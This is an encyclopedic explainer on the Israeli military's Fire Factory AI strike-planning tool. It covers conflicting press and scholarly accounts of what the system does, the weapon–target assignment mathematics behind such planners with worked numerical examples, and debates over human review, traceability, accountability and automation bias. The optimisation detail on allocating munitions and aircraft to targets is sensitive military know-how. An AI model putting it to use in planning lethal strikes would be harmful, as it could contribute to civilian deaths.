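# Fire Factory: the Israeli military's AI strike-planning system

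## What was reported in July 2023

Fire Factory is an artificial-intelligence tool that the Israel Defense Forces (IDF) uses to plan air strikes. It became widely known on 16 July 2023, when Marissa Newman reported on it for Bloomberg in an article that also ran in Bloomberg Law as *Israel Quietly Puts AI Systems at Center of Military Operations* (2023). Newman described a recommendation system that analyzes large amounts of data to select targets for air strikes, and Fire Factory, which then assembles raids on targets the military has approved.

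By Bloomberg Law's account, Fire Factory uses the data on those approved targets to:

- calculate munition loads;
- put the targets in order of priority;
- assign them, by the thousand, to aircraft and drones;
- propose a schedule.

The schedule is only a proposal, so Fire Factory is a decision-support system, meaning software that recommends actions for a person to accept, change or reject.

Newman's information about the software came from the army. Officials told her that both systems were in use but would not comment on specific operations. In The Japan Times' version of the story, an unnamed IDF official adds that people vet and approve both the individual targets and the raid plans. The Jerusalem Post, which followed up within days, identified one officer only as Col. "Uri" of the Information Technology Division. It reported his claim that work that once took hours now took minutes,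 plus a short check by a person. The Post did not specify whether he meant finding targets, planning raids or both.

The interviews came amid a series of disclosures. *The IDF Introduces Artificial Intelligence to the Battlefield*, published on 1 March 2023 by the Lieber Institute at West Point, the US military academy, noted that several high-ranking officers had told the press early that year that Israel was deploying AI tools. In April the army let the Post into the headquarters of its targeting unit. The IDF wanted people to know that it had this kind of software, or at least did not mind, and it controlled how much it disclosed.

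### The targeting cycle and the target bank

Armed forces organise air attacks as a cycle, which American joint doctrine divides into six phases. A commander sets the aims (phase 1). Analysts develop targets and rank them (phase 2), specialists work out which weapons would have the intended effect on each (phase 3), and the commander decides what to attack and assigns forces to it (phase 4). Crews then plan and fly the missions (phase 5), and analysts assess the damage (phase 6) to inform the next cycle.

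Target generation means finding and proposing people, buildings or equipment to attack. It can happen months before a war, for example when analysts conclude that a warehouse holds rockets and the responsible officers approve it as a target. Strike planning means deciding which aircraft attacks which approved target, with what munitions and when. Popular accounts often don't distinguish between the two. Airwars, a group that monitors civilian harm from air strikes, also uses six stages in its explainer *Anatomy Of An AI Kill Chain*, but it goes from "selection" to "strike" with no heading for the planning in between.

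The target bank, the IDF's stored list of targets approved for possible attack, sits between target generation and strike planning. Israel built it up because in earlier conflicts the air force had hit every target it knew of within a few weeks and had none left, according to *Israel's Targeting AI*, from the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a London defence think-tank. In 2019 the government announced a "targeting directorate" to stock the bank before the next war.

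After its visit, The Jerusalem Post reported in April 2023 that the unit was approving around 100 targets in 10 days of work, whereas before 2019 it had found and approved about 10 in the same time. The target bank for Lebanon had grown from hundreds of targets to thousands. The unit had gathered its staff, once spread over many sites, into one place with 200 trained soldiers. The Post attributed the faster pace partly to that move and partly to software that connects scattered pieces of intelligence, which had cut the time needed to "incriminate" a new target from 24 hours to three minutes.

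Inbar Dolinko and Liran Antebi, two Israeli researchers, surveyed the country's military AI a month before the Bloomberg report. In *Embracing the Organized Mess* (2023), they write that the IDF produced 200 high-quality targets in twelve days during its May 2021 operation in Gaza, a number that had previously taken almost a year. That is roughly 170 targets per 10 days, up from five or six, a steeper rise than in the Post's figures but of the same order. The agreement is weak confirmation, because the Post's numbers came from the unit's own briefing and Dolinko and Antebi relied on Israeli press coverage.

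Both sets of figures measure target generation. They are relevant to Fire Factory because every target selected for attack needs an aircraft, a weapon and a time, and a staff that could plan raids by hand against a short list can't do so against a list ten times as long. According to the Post, the air force might previously have taken a target down by hand over an internal telephone line and then typed it into its own system, but by 2023 most of this traffic was electronic. A planning tool that reads target data directly would fit at this handover, though the Post's April article did not describe one.

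### Conflicting descriptions of the system

Newman's list of functions is short and specific. Later writers have used the same name for rather different things.

In its July follow-up, The Jerusalem Post treated Fire Factory and the target bank as the same thing. It said that its April article had covered "the same target bank and AI systems" and that it had visited the office of Fire Factory's commander, a Col. "S." That first-hand access makes the account valuable, but the April article was about finding and approving targets, the unit's staff and their data. It did not mention the name Fire Factory, munition loads, the assignment of aircraft or attack schedules. Col. S.'s unit may also have run the planning software, and the Post may have left it out. More likely, the paper applied Bloomberg's new name to a place it had already visited. The July article suggests this, because it says Fire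 Factory works "in conjunction with another AI platform" and describes S. as an intelligence manager, while Bloomberg's interviewee came from a technology division.

Three more descriptions involve Tal Mimran, an Israeli scholar of international law. He worked on targeting for the Israeli government in earlier operations, according to *Israel is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza* (2023), a report on the website of OPB, a public broadcaster in Oregon. His descriptions do not agree with one another.

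The fullest of them is *Beyond the Headlines* (2024), which he wrote with Magda Pacholska, Gal Dahan and Lena Trabucco for the Lieber Institute. In it, Fire Factory calculates ammunition quantities, proposes timelines, and prioritises and allocates targets, which are the same functions Newman listed. The paper places the system across phases 2 and 3 of the targeting cycle, "target development" and "capabilities analysis". Those labels match the American numbering, but only some of the functions fit those phases. Ranking targets belongs to phase 2 and calculating ammunition to phase 3, while assigning targets to aircraft and timing the attacks come later, in phases 4 and 5. A reader who sees "target development" could easily conclude that Fire Factory finds targets, though none of the functions the paper lists requires that. The paper encourages this reading by likening the system to a blend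 of two US Army programs, Prometheus and FIRESTORM. The comparison with FIRESTORM is fair, since it recommends a weapon for each target, but Prometheus searches satellite imagery to find targets.

In *Targeting Tomorrow*, Mimran described a chain of three systems to SIGNAL, the magazine of AFCEA, a US association for military communications. Alchemist collects information, Fire Factory evaluates it and sorts it into categories from which threats or targets might emerge, and the IDF's Gospel system turns the result into possible targets for attack. In this account, Fire Factory works before a target exists, whereas in Newman's report it starts after the military has approved one. Sorting intelligence is also a different computing task from calculating bomb loads, so the two descriptions are hard to reconcile unless the name covers several programs.

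In *Artificial Intelligence in the Israel-Hamas War*, published in the Winter 2026 issue of the journal *JUSTICE*, Mimran (2026) wrote that Fire Factory "analyzes datasets, and proposes potential targets for airstrikes". That is almost exactly what Newman reported about the other system in her report, the one that recommends targets. A mix-up of the two systems would explain Mimran's description. Accounts of Alchemist also differ. Dolinko and Antebi write that it detects targets visually in real time, while Mimran, citing their study, writes that it merges data on a shared platform to warn of threats.

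Newman's account has the most direct sourcing. It came from IDF officials and names the operations the software performs, and older material supports it. The term "fire factory" was in use before 2023 with much the same meaning. According to a summary by Rohit Kumar Sharma, an Indian defence analyst, *The Human Machine Team*, a 2021 book published under the pen name Brigadier General Y.S., contrasts an "intelligence factory" that uses data to create targets with a "fire factory" that engages them at the right time and with suitable weapons. The book's "fire factory" was an idea about how armies work rather than a product, but whoever named the software probably drew on it. Dolinko and Antebi also reported that the IDF had unnamed systems able to prioritise hundreds and thousands of targets and examine which armaments could be used against them. They covered these under command and control,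 separately from Gospel and the other intelligence tools.

The evidence for the strike-planning account is limited. Nobody outside the army has published an examination of Fire Factory, and the officials who described it had an interest in presenting it as a planning aid that starts only after people have approved the targets. Still, this account comes from the sources closest to the people who run the system. The Post's own April article does not support its version, and Mimran's descriptions differ from one another.

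Later writers changed Bloomberg's description of the data Fire Factory uses. Newman wrote that the software uses data about "military-approved targets", which most naturally means targets waiting to be attacked. Shortly afterwards, Ynetnews' *IDF uses AI in airstrikes, report*, a summary of her article, described the software as examining "data from previous attacks". By February 2024, a Lieber Institute article was referring to historical data about previously authorised strike targets. A program that schedules strikes needs the list of waiting targets, but it would need historical data only if it learned from experience. It could then repeat earlier planners' habits, for instance by recommending the loads they had tended to choose. Fire Factory quite possibly does learn from past strikes, but the idea seems to come from paraphrases of Newman's article, and her sentence does not support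 it.

### Who built it, and when the IDF first used it

The sources do not establish who built Fire Factory. Ynetnews reported that Israeli security contractors developed some of the IDF's AI systems and the military developed others, but did not say which group included Fire Factory. It added that the IDF does not comment on private defence contracts. Dolinko and Antebi attributed one system that helps plan the IDF's attacks and coordinates its units to the army's Computer and IT Directorate, and Col. Uri, who appeared in Bloomberg's report, came from an information technology division. These details are equally consistent with an in-house system and with one that a contractor built and the directorate runs.

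Fire Factory can also be confused with the similarly named Fire Weaver, a separate system from the Israeli arms company Rafael that links sensors to weapons and picks the best-placed shooter for a target. Mimran discusses Fire Weaver a few lines after Fire Factory. Cranny-Evans reported in *IDF orders Fire Weaver network fire control system* that Rafael developed Fire Weaver jointly with the defence ministry's research directorate and the IDF's ground forces, for use in armoured brigades. Rafael's role in Fire Weaver is not evidence of who made Fire Factory.

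The date of first use is nearly as uncertain. The only precise claim comes from Noah Sylvia, an analyst at RUSI, who wrote in *The Israeli Military's Use of AI in Gaza* (2025) that Fire Factory made its combat debut in the 2021 operations against Gaza and enabled rapid planning of air strikes there. Sylvia agrees with Newman about the system's function, but cites no source for the date and was writing four years after the event. When Dolinko and Antebi discussed the same 2021 operation, much closer to the time, they named Alchemist, Gospel and a classified project called Depth of Wisdom, but not Fire Factory. This doesn't refute Sylvia, since they were writing about intelligence tools and might not have named a planning tool, but it leaves the 2021 date resting on one analyst's statement. The firm date is July 2023, by which time officials were describing the system as in use.

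Fire Factory's later history is also unclear. After Israel's war with Iran, Col. Rotem Beshi, head of the army's Matzpen unit for operational data and software, credited a new system, LOCHEM, with managing the planning of strikes on Iranian targets. All Israel News, which relayed Beshi's interview with the Post, reported that LOCHEM helped set priorities and plan whole waves of attacks. This sounds similar to Fire Factory's work, but no public source establishes whether LOCHEM replaced Fire Factory, grew out of it or is unrelated to it.

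### Why the description matters for oversight

Where the human check falls depends on which description is right. If Fire Factory only plans raids, someone has judged every target before the software handles it, and the officer who reviews its output has to check loads, aircraft, order and timing. If it proposes targets, as in the *JUSTICE* account, the reviewing officer has to catch any wrong building or person by going back to the intelligence behind each target. If it sorts raw intelligence, as Mimran told SIGNAL, a vehicle or person put in the wrong category may affect what analysts see long before anyone considers either a target. The IDF official's assurance that people approve "individual targets and air raid plans" is easiest to understand if Newman's description is right, with one approval for each of the two systems.

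Even as described, strike planning involves more than logistics. The law of armed conflict requires an attacker to weigh the expected harm to civilians against the military gain, and that harm depends heavily on the size of the bomb and the time of the strike. A plan can therefore cause excessive civilian harm even if the target was lawful when approved.

Target approvals can also become outdated. The Jerusalem Post reported in April 2023 that IDF staff recheck targets from the target bank shortly before an attack, to confirm that the military object is still there and that no new civilians have come into the line of fire. A program that proposes the order and timing of strikes on thousands of targets also proposes, in practice, how long people will have to make those checks.

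## How software turns approved targets into a strike schedule

The IDF has not published Fire Factory's algorithm, and the officials who described the system in July 2023 listed its functions without explaining its method. Any tool that assigns targets to aircraft and works out their loads has to solve some version of the weapon–target assignment problem. This problem belongs to operations research, the mathematics of allocating limited resources, and researchers have worked on it since the 1950s. Public sources don't establish which version Fire Factory solves, or how.

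### The assignment problem

In its basic form the problem has four inputs:

- a value for each target, which expresses how much the commander wants to destroy it;
- the chance that a given aircraft succeeds against a given target;
- the number of aircraft and weapons available;
- any limits on how planners may use them.

The program produces a list of which aircraft attack which targets. To score a plan, it multiplies each target's value by the probability that the attack on it succeeds, then adds up the results. The best plan has the highest total. If several aircraft attack the same target independently, the probability of success is one minus the probability that they all fail. *Distributed Marginal Return* (Mammadov, Pearce and colleagues, 2026) states the same goal in reverse, as minimising the target value expected to survive plus the cost of the weapons used.

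A program can decide munition loads and target assignments in the same calculation. *Probabilistic Weapon-Target Allocation Models for the Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2026) formulates the problem as choosing how many weapons of each type to use against each target, within the available stock of each type.

To build a schedule, the program also has to decide whether an aircraft attacks a target in a particular time slot, under further limits such as not assigning an aircraft to two missions at once. Mammadov and colleagues cite models that penalise missed arrival times, and others in which the chance of success falls as time passes. They also distinguish the static problem, where nothing changes once planning starts, from the dynamic one, where the program revises its assignments after each round of attacks. Other software may handle some of the related work. *The first AI war?*,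 a Ynetnews article on the 2026 war with Iran, reports that an AI team in the Israeli air force's Ofek 324 unit wrote separate applications to plan safe routes for strike aircraft.

Planners use software because the number of possible plans grows very quickly with the number of aircraft and targets. There are about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ ways to match 20 aircraft one-to-one with 20 targets, and a computer checking a billion per second would need 77 years to get through them. In practice, no program checks them all. For strict one-to-one matching, the Hungarian method, from the 1950s, finds the best plan without checking every one, and an ordinary laptop can run it on 20 aircraft in a fraction of a second.

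The problem becomes much harder when several aircraft may attack the same target, because the second adds less than the first and the program can no longer score each pairing of aircraft and target separately. This version is NP-complete, which means no known method can guarantee the best answer to every large case in a reasonable time. According to Mammadov and colleagues, exact methods work for small or simplified cases, while larger ones need heuristics, which usually find a good plan but don't guarantee the best one.

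An exact method can still handle a fair number of targets if the planner accepts a small margin of error. Dirik (2010), in *Maximizing Strike Planning Efficiency for a Given Class of Targets*, built a strike planner for the Turkish Air Force using a commercial solver and Excel spreadsheets. His program first maximizes the number of targets attacked, allowing for their priority and the damage the commander wants, and then looks for the cheapest plan that does equally well. In tests with 100 targets, he let the solver stop once its plan was provably within 0.7 per cent of the best. The second step cut costs by about half compared with plans that ignored cost. Dirik took the targets as given and left out routes and timing, so his program covers only part of what officials attributed to Fire Factory. With thousands of targets to plan for, Fire Factory probably uses heuristics or accepts a similar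 margin, but this is an inference from the size of the task.

### A worked example

Suppose there are two aircraft and two targets. Aircraft A has a 0.8 chance of success against target 1 and 0.7 against target 2. Aircraft B's chances are 0.5 and 0.3. Target 1 is worth 10 and target 2 is worth 6.

Sending aircraft A to target 1 and aircraft B to target 2 scores 0.8 × 10 + 0.3 × 6 = 9.8. The reverse scores 0.5 × 10 + 0.7 × 6 = 9.2, so the program chooses the first plan. A is the better aircraft against both targets, but its advantage over B adds more to the total score at target 1.

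Now suppose that someone raises the value of target 2 from 6 to 8, and nothing else changes:

| Plan | Score if target 2 is worth 6 | Score if target 2 is worth 8 |
|---|---|---|
| A to target 1, B to target 2 | 9.8 | 10.4 |
| B to target 1, A to target 2 | 9.2 | 10.6 |
| Both to target 1 | 9.0 | 9.0 |
| Both to target 2 | 4.7 | 6.3 |

The reverse plan now scores higher. The switch happens when target 2 is worth 7.5, where the two plans score the same. If target 2 is worth less than about 3.3, the best plan is to send both aircraft to target 1 and none to target 2.

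The success chances matter just as much. With the original values, the reverse plan is better if A's chance against target 1 drops from 0.8 to below 0.74. An estimate for a strike that nobody has flown yet could easily be off by that much.

The choice of algorithm can also change the plan. One common heuristic, maximum marginal return, makes the single assignment that adds most to the score, then repeats with what remains. When target 2 is worth 8, the heuristic first sends A to target 1, which adds 8 points. It then sends B to target 2, for a total of 10.4. Swapping the two aircraft's targets would score slightly more, 10.6.

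So whoever sets the values and limits shapes the plan, even if that person never looks at a schedule. A reviewer who receives only the finished schedule sees "A to target 1, B to target 2", but not that target 2 was worth 6, that a value of 8 would have reversed the plan, or that the alternative scored only 6 per cent less. The published accounts of Fire Factory don't say whether the reviewing officer can see any of this, or who sets the values. Officials said the software ranks targets by priority, so it may calculate the values itself, from a rule someone wrote or a pattern it learned from data.

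Software can make these choices easier to see. *Probabilistic Weapon-Target Allocation Models for the Critical Infrastructure Protection* treats the cost of weapons as a second objective, which leads to a set of plans in which spending less would always mean achieving less. An officer who gets the whole set has to make the trade-off knowingly, rather than approve a single schedule in which it has already been made.

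### How a limit on civilian harm would work

A cap on expected civilian harm would be another limit in the calculation. Suppose that sending A to target 1 carries an expected harm of 3, in whatever unit the army uses, and every other pairing carries 1. The plan that scores 9.8 then has a total expected harm of 4, and the reverse plan, which scores 9.2, has a total of 2. If the cap for the whole plan is 3, the program must reject the first and propose the second.

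If the cap of 3 applies to each strike separately, the first plan passes because no single strike exceeds it. But a per-strike cap doesn't limit the total. A thousand strikes that each just meet it add up to an expected harm of 3,000. In *Israel's leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*, Ben Daniel (2026) makes this objection to the bombing of Gaza. He argues that officers could approve each strike on its own terms while the strikes together killed on an enormous scale. He writes mainly about the mass production of targets, but the same arithmetic applies to planning. A scheduling program is well suited to adding up expected harm across a whole campaign, provided it is set up to do so.

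Some real rules have been stricter than any numerical cap. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?*, David Deptula, a retired US Air Force general, recalls planners telling him in 2015 that they could not attack some targets in Syria unless they were completely certain of causing no collateral damage. An assignment program would apply such a rule by deleting the forbidden pairings before it started calculating.

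Designers can also include harm in the score instead of capping it. In *Effect-based weapon-target assignment with minimised collateral damage*, Bogdanowicz, Tolano and Patel (2016) present an algorithm designed to achieve the effects the planner wants while minimising collateral damage and "overkill", or destruction beyond those effects. They report that the reduction in collateral damage far outweighed what they gave up on overkill.

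When a plan's score includes a penalty for harm, a valuable enough target can outweigh that penalty. If each unit of harm in the example lowers the score by half a point, the less harmful plan wins by 8.2 to 7.8. If the value of target 1 rises from 10 to 12, the more harmful plan wins by 9.4 to 9.2. The plan-wide cap of 3 would rule out the more harmful plan regardless of the targets' value.

An optimiser reduces civilian harm only if its limits or its score include that harm. Mammadov and colleagues write in their introduction that advanced assignment algorithms "minimize collateral damage", but their formula includes only target value and weapon cost. No source describes how Fire Factory treats civilian harm. It could cap or penalise expected harm, or leave the matter entirely to the officers who approve targets and plans.

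### Puzzle and FIRESTORM

The closest documented match to Fire Factory's functions is Puzzle, a commercial decision-support suite. Rafael, which also makes Fire Weaver, launched it at the Paris Air Show in June 2023, a few weeks before the Bloomberg report. *Paris Air Show 2023* (Savage, 2023) describes its four parts, which customers can buy separately. One handles imagery and another handles intercepted signals. The third, Targets, presents possible targets, and the fourth, Force, constructs attack plans and assigns targets to "effectors", the industry's word for weapons and the platforms that carry them. A Rafael executive acknowledged similarities with Fire Weaver but said that Puzzle was better suited to larger forces and long-range missions.

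Rafael's announcement in Asia Pacific Defence Reporter adds that Force times attacks for cumulative effect and reallocates resources as intelligence changes. *Rafael Unveils Next-Generation Puzzle AI Decision-Support Suite At Singapore Airshow 2026* (Egozi, 2026) reports that in the updated suite, Force also simulates outcomes to improve the allocation of munitions and platforms, while people make the final decisions. These are the manufacturer's descriptions of its own product and include no test results.

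Force and Fire Factory both take existing targets and produce a timed plan with weapons allocated. However, in the 2026 version of Puzzle, the Targets module ranks the targets, whereas officials said Fire Factory did this itself. No public source equates Puzzle with Fire Factory. They may be similar only because Israeli military and civilian engineers were working on the same problem.

The US Army tried out Prometheus and FIRESTORM, the two programs in the Lieber Institute comparison, in its Project Convergence exercises. Prometheus, which finds the targets, is a machine-learning tool, as Suits reported in *AI software prototype expedites Army sensor, shooter capabilities* (2020). FIRESTORM is used once the targets are found. An Army general quoted in C4ISRNET's *The Army just conducted a massive test of its battlefield artificial intelligence* (2020) called it "a computer brain that recommends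 the best shooter".

FIRESTORM partly resembles Fire Factory, which, by the officials' account, works through a long list of approved targets. But FIRESTORM responds to threats as they appear and picks a weapon within seconds, often for ground troops, so it has at least as much in common with Fire Weaver.

FIRESTORM is still a useful comparison because its manager, Ketula Patel, discussed how it works. In AFCEA's *Soldiers and Commanders to Assess FIRESTORM AI Technology* (2021), she describes a decision tree with many factors and says the aim is to find the best shooter for a target instead of any available one. According to the article, the system cut a process of almost 20 minutes to 32 seconds. Patel said the team had no quantified data yet on the quality of the choices and planned to develop a "cost metric" through simulations in fiscal year 2022. She shares her name with a co-author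 of the 2016 paper on collateral damage and is probably the same person, but that doesn't establish that FIRESTORM uses the paper's algorithm.

### What "AI" may mean here

None of Fire Factory's listed functions requires a system trained on data, although Bloomberg called it an artificial intelligence "model", a word many readers now associate with such systems. *An Air Mission Planning Algorithm Using Decision Analysis and Mixed Integer Programming*, a paper from the 1990s, used conventional optimisation to allocate the number and type of aircraft and munitions to each target, with escorts. Dirik's spreadsheet planner did similar work in 2010 without machine learning.

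Whether such a program counts as AI depends on the definition. Slides from DSIAC (2022), a US defence information centre, list optimisation and search as a branch of AI alongside machine learning, which would include any assignment solver. The same program could count as ordinary software under the European Commission's guidelines on the EU's AI Act. Data Protection Report's *The Commission’s guidelines on AI systems* (2025) explains that they exclude systems that improve or speed up established methods of mathematical optimisation, in some cases even where machine learning is involved. The Act does not apply to military systems, and ICCL's *AI system definition guidelines fail to provide clarity* (2025), from an Irish civil liberties group, criticises how the guidelines interpret the Act's definition.

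Machine learning could be used in several parts of a strike planner, most likely to estimate the chances of success. *MDA*, from the American company OptTek, describes a missile-defence prototype in which models trained on simulated battles predict the chance that each weapon destroys each target, and a separate optimiser uses those predictions to recommend assignments. A planner could also learn target priorities or typical loads from past raids, which would fit the later reports that Fire Factory uses data from previous attacks. *Generalized Intelligence for Tactical Decision-Making* (2025) applies a large language model, the technology behind chatbots, to the dynamic version of the problem.

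The difference affects what an officer can check. With a conventional optimiser, a reviewer with access to the inputs can change a value from 6 to 8, rerun the program and see whether the plan changes. The reviewer can still do this if a trained model supplies the success chances, but may be unable to find out why the model gave aircraft A a chance of 0.8 and not 0.7. That difference is large enough to reverse the plan in the example above.

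## Human oversight: the officials' case and the critics' case

The officials who described Fire Factory defended it mainly by saying that people approve each target and each raid plan. DailyAI's *Israel deploys advanced AI onto the battlefield* (2023), a summary of Bloomberg's report, identifies Col. Uri as head of the army's digital transformation unit. He claimed that the software cut hours of work to minutes, "with a few more minutes for human review".

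The fullest public account of the approval procedure is in a 2026 article for *JUSTICE* by Mimran, who as a reservist advised the chief of the army's southern command on operational law. Mimran describes a process in which a trained intelligence analyst has to identify each target and an authorised intelligence officer has to approve it. Legal advisers, engineers and senior intelligence officers then review the suggested targets in a "Target Room", and only a military commander can decide to use force. The commander is supposed to start from the underlying sensor data, image timestamps and intercepted communications, and add professional judgement.

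All of these steps concern targets. Mimran writes that the IDF uses such systems only while gathering intelligence, early in a target's "life cycle", and that later stages check the results. If officials described Fire Factory accurately to Bloomberg, Mimran's account can't apply to it, because the system starts with targets that have already passed those checks. No public source sets out who approves a raid plan, what that person sees or how often anyone sends a plan back.

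Officials also told The Jerusalem Post that the AI's precision had radically reduced mistakes. The Post's own examples were more than 20 drone strikes in Jenin in July 2023, which by its account killed 12 combatants and no civilians, and two short conflicts with Gaza in which far fewer civilians died than in earlier ones. It gave no error rate for before or after the software arrived. The operations were also small and would hardly have tested a program meant to schedule thousands of strikes. Better intelligence or smaller bombs could equally explain the results. The Post added that when civilians did die in Gaza, officers had mostly known and accepted the risk. That is a fair defence of the software, but it also means more accurate software would not have prevented those deaths.

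### Traceability and explainability

Uri conceded that the inner workings of neural networks and other complex components are hard to understand. He told Bloomberg that with these he was sometimes "satisfied with traceability, not explainability". He wanted to understand and monitor the critical parts of the process, even without knowing what every artificial neuron was doing. In the remarks The Jerusalem Post quoted, he did not say whether Fire Factory contains such components.

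Explainability means being able to say why a system produced a given output. Traceability means being able to reconstruct the data and steps behind that output, even without knowing why the model weighed them as it did. Suppose a plan assigns an aircraft to bomb a warehouse at 2 a.m. A good trace would show who approved the warehouse as a target and when, which aircraft were available, and the program's estimated chance of success, 0.8. An officer could see from it that the approval was four months old, or that someone had entered the wrong coordinates. The trace wouldn't show how a trained model had arrived at the 0.8 estimate.

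Traceability is a reasonable standard for the part of a planner that matches aircraft to targets, because an officer can rerun a conventional optimiser with different inputs. It is a weaker standard for any estimates of success or civilian harm that come from a model trained on data.

Mimran asks for somewhat more than Uri does. He recommends that commanders know which data feed a system, how it weights them and where it is vulnerable, but a bare trace leaves out the weighting. Elsewhere in the article he goes further, writing that states must be able to explain every decision. The Lieber Institute's *Targeting in the Black Box* raises the same difficulty from the legal side by considering how well the existing law of war fits models whose workings even their designers don't understand.

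A trace also helps only if someone reads it. An investigator may have weeks to do that, but the officer approving a raid has minutes. Traceability therefore addresses critics' concerns about finding out what went wrong better than their concerns about how the officer can know that the plan is sound.

### Who is responsible for a mistake

In 2023 remarks to Bloomberg, reproduced by DailyAI, Mimran asked "who do we blame for the mistake?" if the AI miscalculates and nobody can explain why. He added that an error could wipe out an entire family. In Inquirer Technology's *Israel uses AI to facilitate military operations* (2023), he also asks how anyone can justify trusting an unexplained decision when lives are at stake.

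The Jerusalem Post considered whom a prosecutor might charge if an error in the AI target bank killed civilians. It argued that the commander of the target bank, an intelligence manager, could hardly answer for technical failures beyond his expertise. The engineers built the system but may have had nothing to do with the attack. The drone pilot would have carried out a decision that, as far as he knew, both the AI and an intelligence officer had approved. The Post asked whether this arrangement makes accountability impossible, and urged Israel to work out how to hold someone responsible before the first such case.

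The Post's list leaves out the officer who approved the strike. If the officials' account is right, whoever approved the target and the plan is the obvious person to question. An officer who had the time and information to catch the error can fairly be held responsible for missing it. If the officer had neither, responsibility shifts to whoever designed the review procedure.

Another reply is that armies rarely hold anyone to account for battlefield mistakes, with or without AI. Mimran and his co-authors called such accountability "virtually nonexistent" in their 2024 Lieber Institute paper, but conceded that a system unable to explain its outputs is likely to make alleged violations harder to investigate. The IDF's General Staff Fact-Finding and Assessment Mechanism examines exceptional incidents. Just Security's *Expert Backgrounder* describes decisions on five incidents in Gaza that the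 mechanism had reviewed, with casualties that included aid workers and a young child. Such an investigation could use a record of who approved what and on which data. The mechanism's existence weakens the claim that nobody would investigate, but it doesn't show that the mechanism could assign blame for a software error.

In 2023, Mimran proposed limiting the IDF's AI to defence. He told Bloomberg that at some point someone has to make a decision based on values, and that AI can't be relied on for that. Officials could answer that people make those decisions when they approve targets and plans, but that answer is incomplete because the values assigned to targets shape a plan before any reviewer sees it.

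A defence-only rule would also, oddly, permit a more autonomous system than the one it forbids. The Lieber Institute paper classes Iron Dome, which shoots down incoming rockets, as an autonomous weapon system, but treats Fire Factory, which needs approval for its plans, as decision support. The distinction makes some sense, since a mistaken interception will usually kill fewer people than a mistaken air strike. But the rule would also forbid a planning tool that kept expected civilian harm across a campaign under a cap.

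By February 2024, Mimran seemed to have changed sides. The Lieber Institute paper criticizes commentary on the IDF's AI as based on misunderstandings, and it defends Gospel as a support tool whose recommendations commanders may disregard. Yet it also calls the questions about explainability valid, especially when a system proposes people as targets, and says that over-trust is hard to avoid in intense fighting. It does not repeat his call to keep AI out of attacks. His concerns stayed much the same, but in 2026 he asked for milder measures, namely a human in the decision loop and a legal review of tools such as Fire Factory. Some of the difference may come from comparing press quotations with a paper that had three other authors.

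### Removing the human, and testing the system

Catherine Connolly, a researcher at the campaign group Stop Killer Robots, told Bloomberg that it would take "just a software change" to make semi-autonomous systems fully autonomous. As DailyAI quotes her, she was speaking of such systems in general. Her point is partly right about Fire Factory. If the approval step is a button on a screen, a programmer could remove it quickly, but the schedule would still go to aircrews and drone operators, and under the army's own rules only a commander may decide to use force. Any software with an approval step could lose it in the same way, so the possibility is little evidence of what the IDF intends. A more realistic danger is that the approval step remains but each approval covers more strikes.

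Connolly also asked how anyone could know that a system is accurate unless someone had already trained and tested it on people. Engineers can test much of a strike planner without doing this. They can run it on invented targets, as Dirik did with his Turkish planner, or on records of old raids, and compare its schedules with those of experienced staff. The US military ran a trial of this sort, DASH 2, in Las Vegas. iHLS's *Human-AI Collaboration Tested to Improve Battlefield Decision-Making* reports that AI tools from two developers produced more than 6,000 options for 20 mission scenarios in an hour, about 30 times faster than human teams and with comparable accuracy.

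Her objection is stronger against the estimates a planner relies on. The only way to fully check a predicted chance of success or number of civilian deaths is to compare it with the results of real strikes. A simulation tests whether the program uses its estimates well, but a program with wrong estimates will still pass if the simulation contains the same errors. Israeli officials have published no results from either kind of test for Fire Factory.

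### What "a few more minutes" could mean

Uri's phrase could mean a few minutes for each target or a few minutes for a whole plan. The table illustrates how large the difference is, using invented numbers for a plan of 1,000 assignments.

| How officers use the time | Time per assignment | Total officer time |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes for the whole plan | 0.6 seconds | 10 minutes |
| 10 minutes for each assignment | 10 minutes | about 167 hours |
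| 10 minutes on a sample of 20 | 30 seconds for 20, none for 980 | 10 minutes |

Nobody can read an assignment in 0.6 seconds, let alone judge it. If each review took 10 minutes, 20 officers would need more than eight hours to check all 1,000 assignments, which would use up most of the time the software had saved. Sampling is a sensible way to check quality, but it does little to protect any particular building. If 10 of the 1,000 assignments were faulty, a random sample of 20 would include at least one of them only about 18 per cent of the time.

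Uri may have had smaller plans in mind. Planning that once took a staff hours probably did not cover a raid on 1,000 targets. Ten minutes for a dozen assignments would leave 50 seconds for each. A 1,000-target plan is still relevant because officials told Bloomberg that Fire Factory assigns thousands of targets, though they did not say whether it does so in one plan.

The best defence of a brief review is that people have already approved every target, so the officer with the schedule can concentrate on the order of attack, the overall scale and anything unusual. When staff wrote the plans, commanders approved them in roughly this way, without checking every line, but a staff officer had already thought about each line. When software writes the plan, the reviewer may be the first person to consider whether a particular bomb and time of attack suit a particular building.

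The reviewer also sees only what the program presents. Talbert (2026), in *The Triage Trap*, warns that AI can determine which options reach a commander before the commander has weighed any alternatives. A reviewer could use a few minutes much more effectively if the program offered alternative schedules and flagged old approvals and unusually large loads.

### Experiments on automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation too readily. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) lists it among the things that weaken a decision-maker's ability to apply the law. Shereshevsky (2026), in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, objects that legal scholars often assume this bias without evidence and overlook its opposite, algorithm aversion, in which people reject even good advice from a machine.

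Both relying on an automated system and rejecting its output can lead to deaths. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) recounts how errors in the Patriot air-defence system and a habit of relying on its automatic settings contributed to two accidents that killed three people in 2003. In 1988 the crew of the USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026) reports that the ship's combat system had identified the aircraft correctly and the crew rejected its output.

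Horowitz and Kahn ran one of the largest experiments on the question, with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants had seconds to decide whether a partly hidden aircraft was friendly or hostile. They then received advice, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer, which they did in 23 per cent of the rounds with advice. When the advice came from an AI, the estimated rate was 20 per cent for people with the least background in AI, 25 per cent for those with a moderate background and 16 per cent for those with the most. Having some knowledge of AI apparently made people more willing to defer to it than having very little. But the advice was randomly right or wrong, so changing an answer was often correct.

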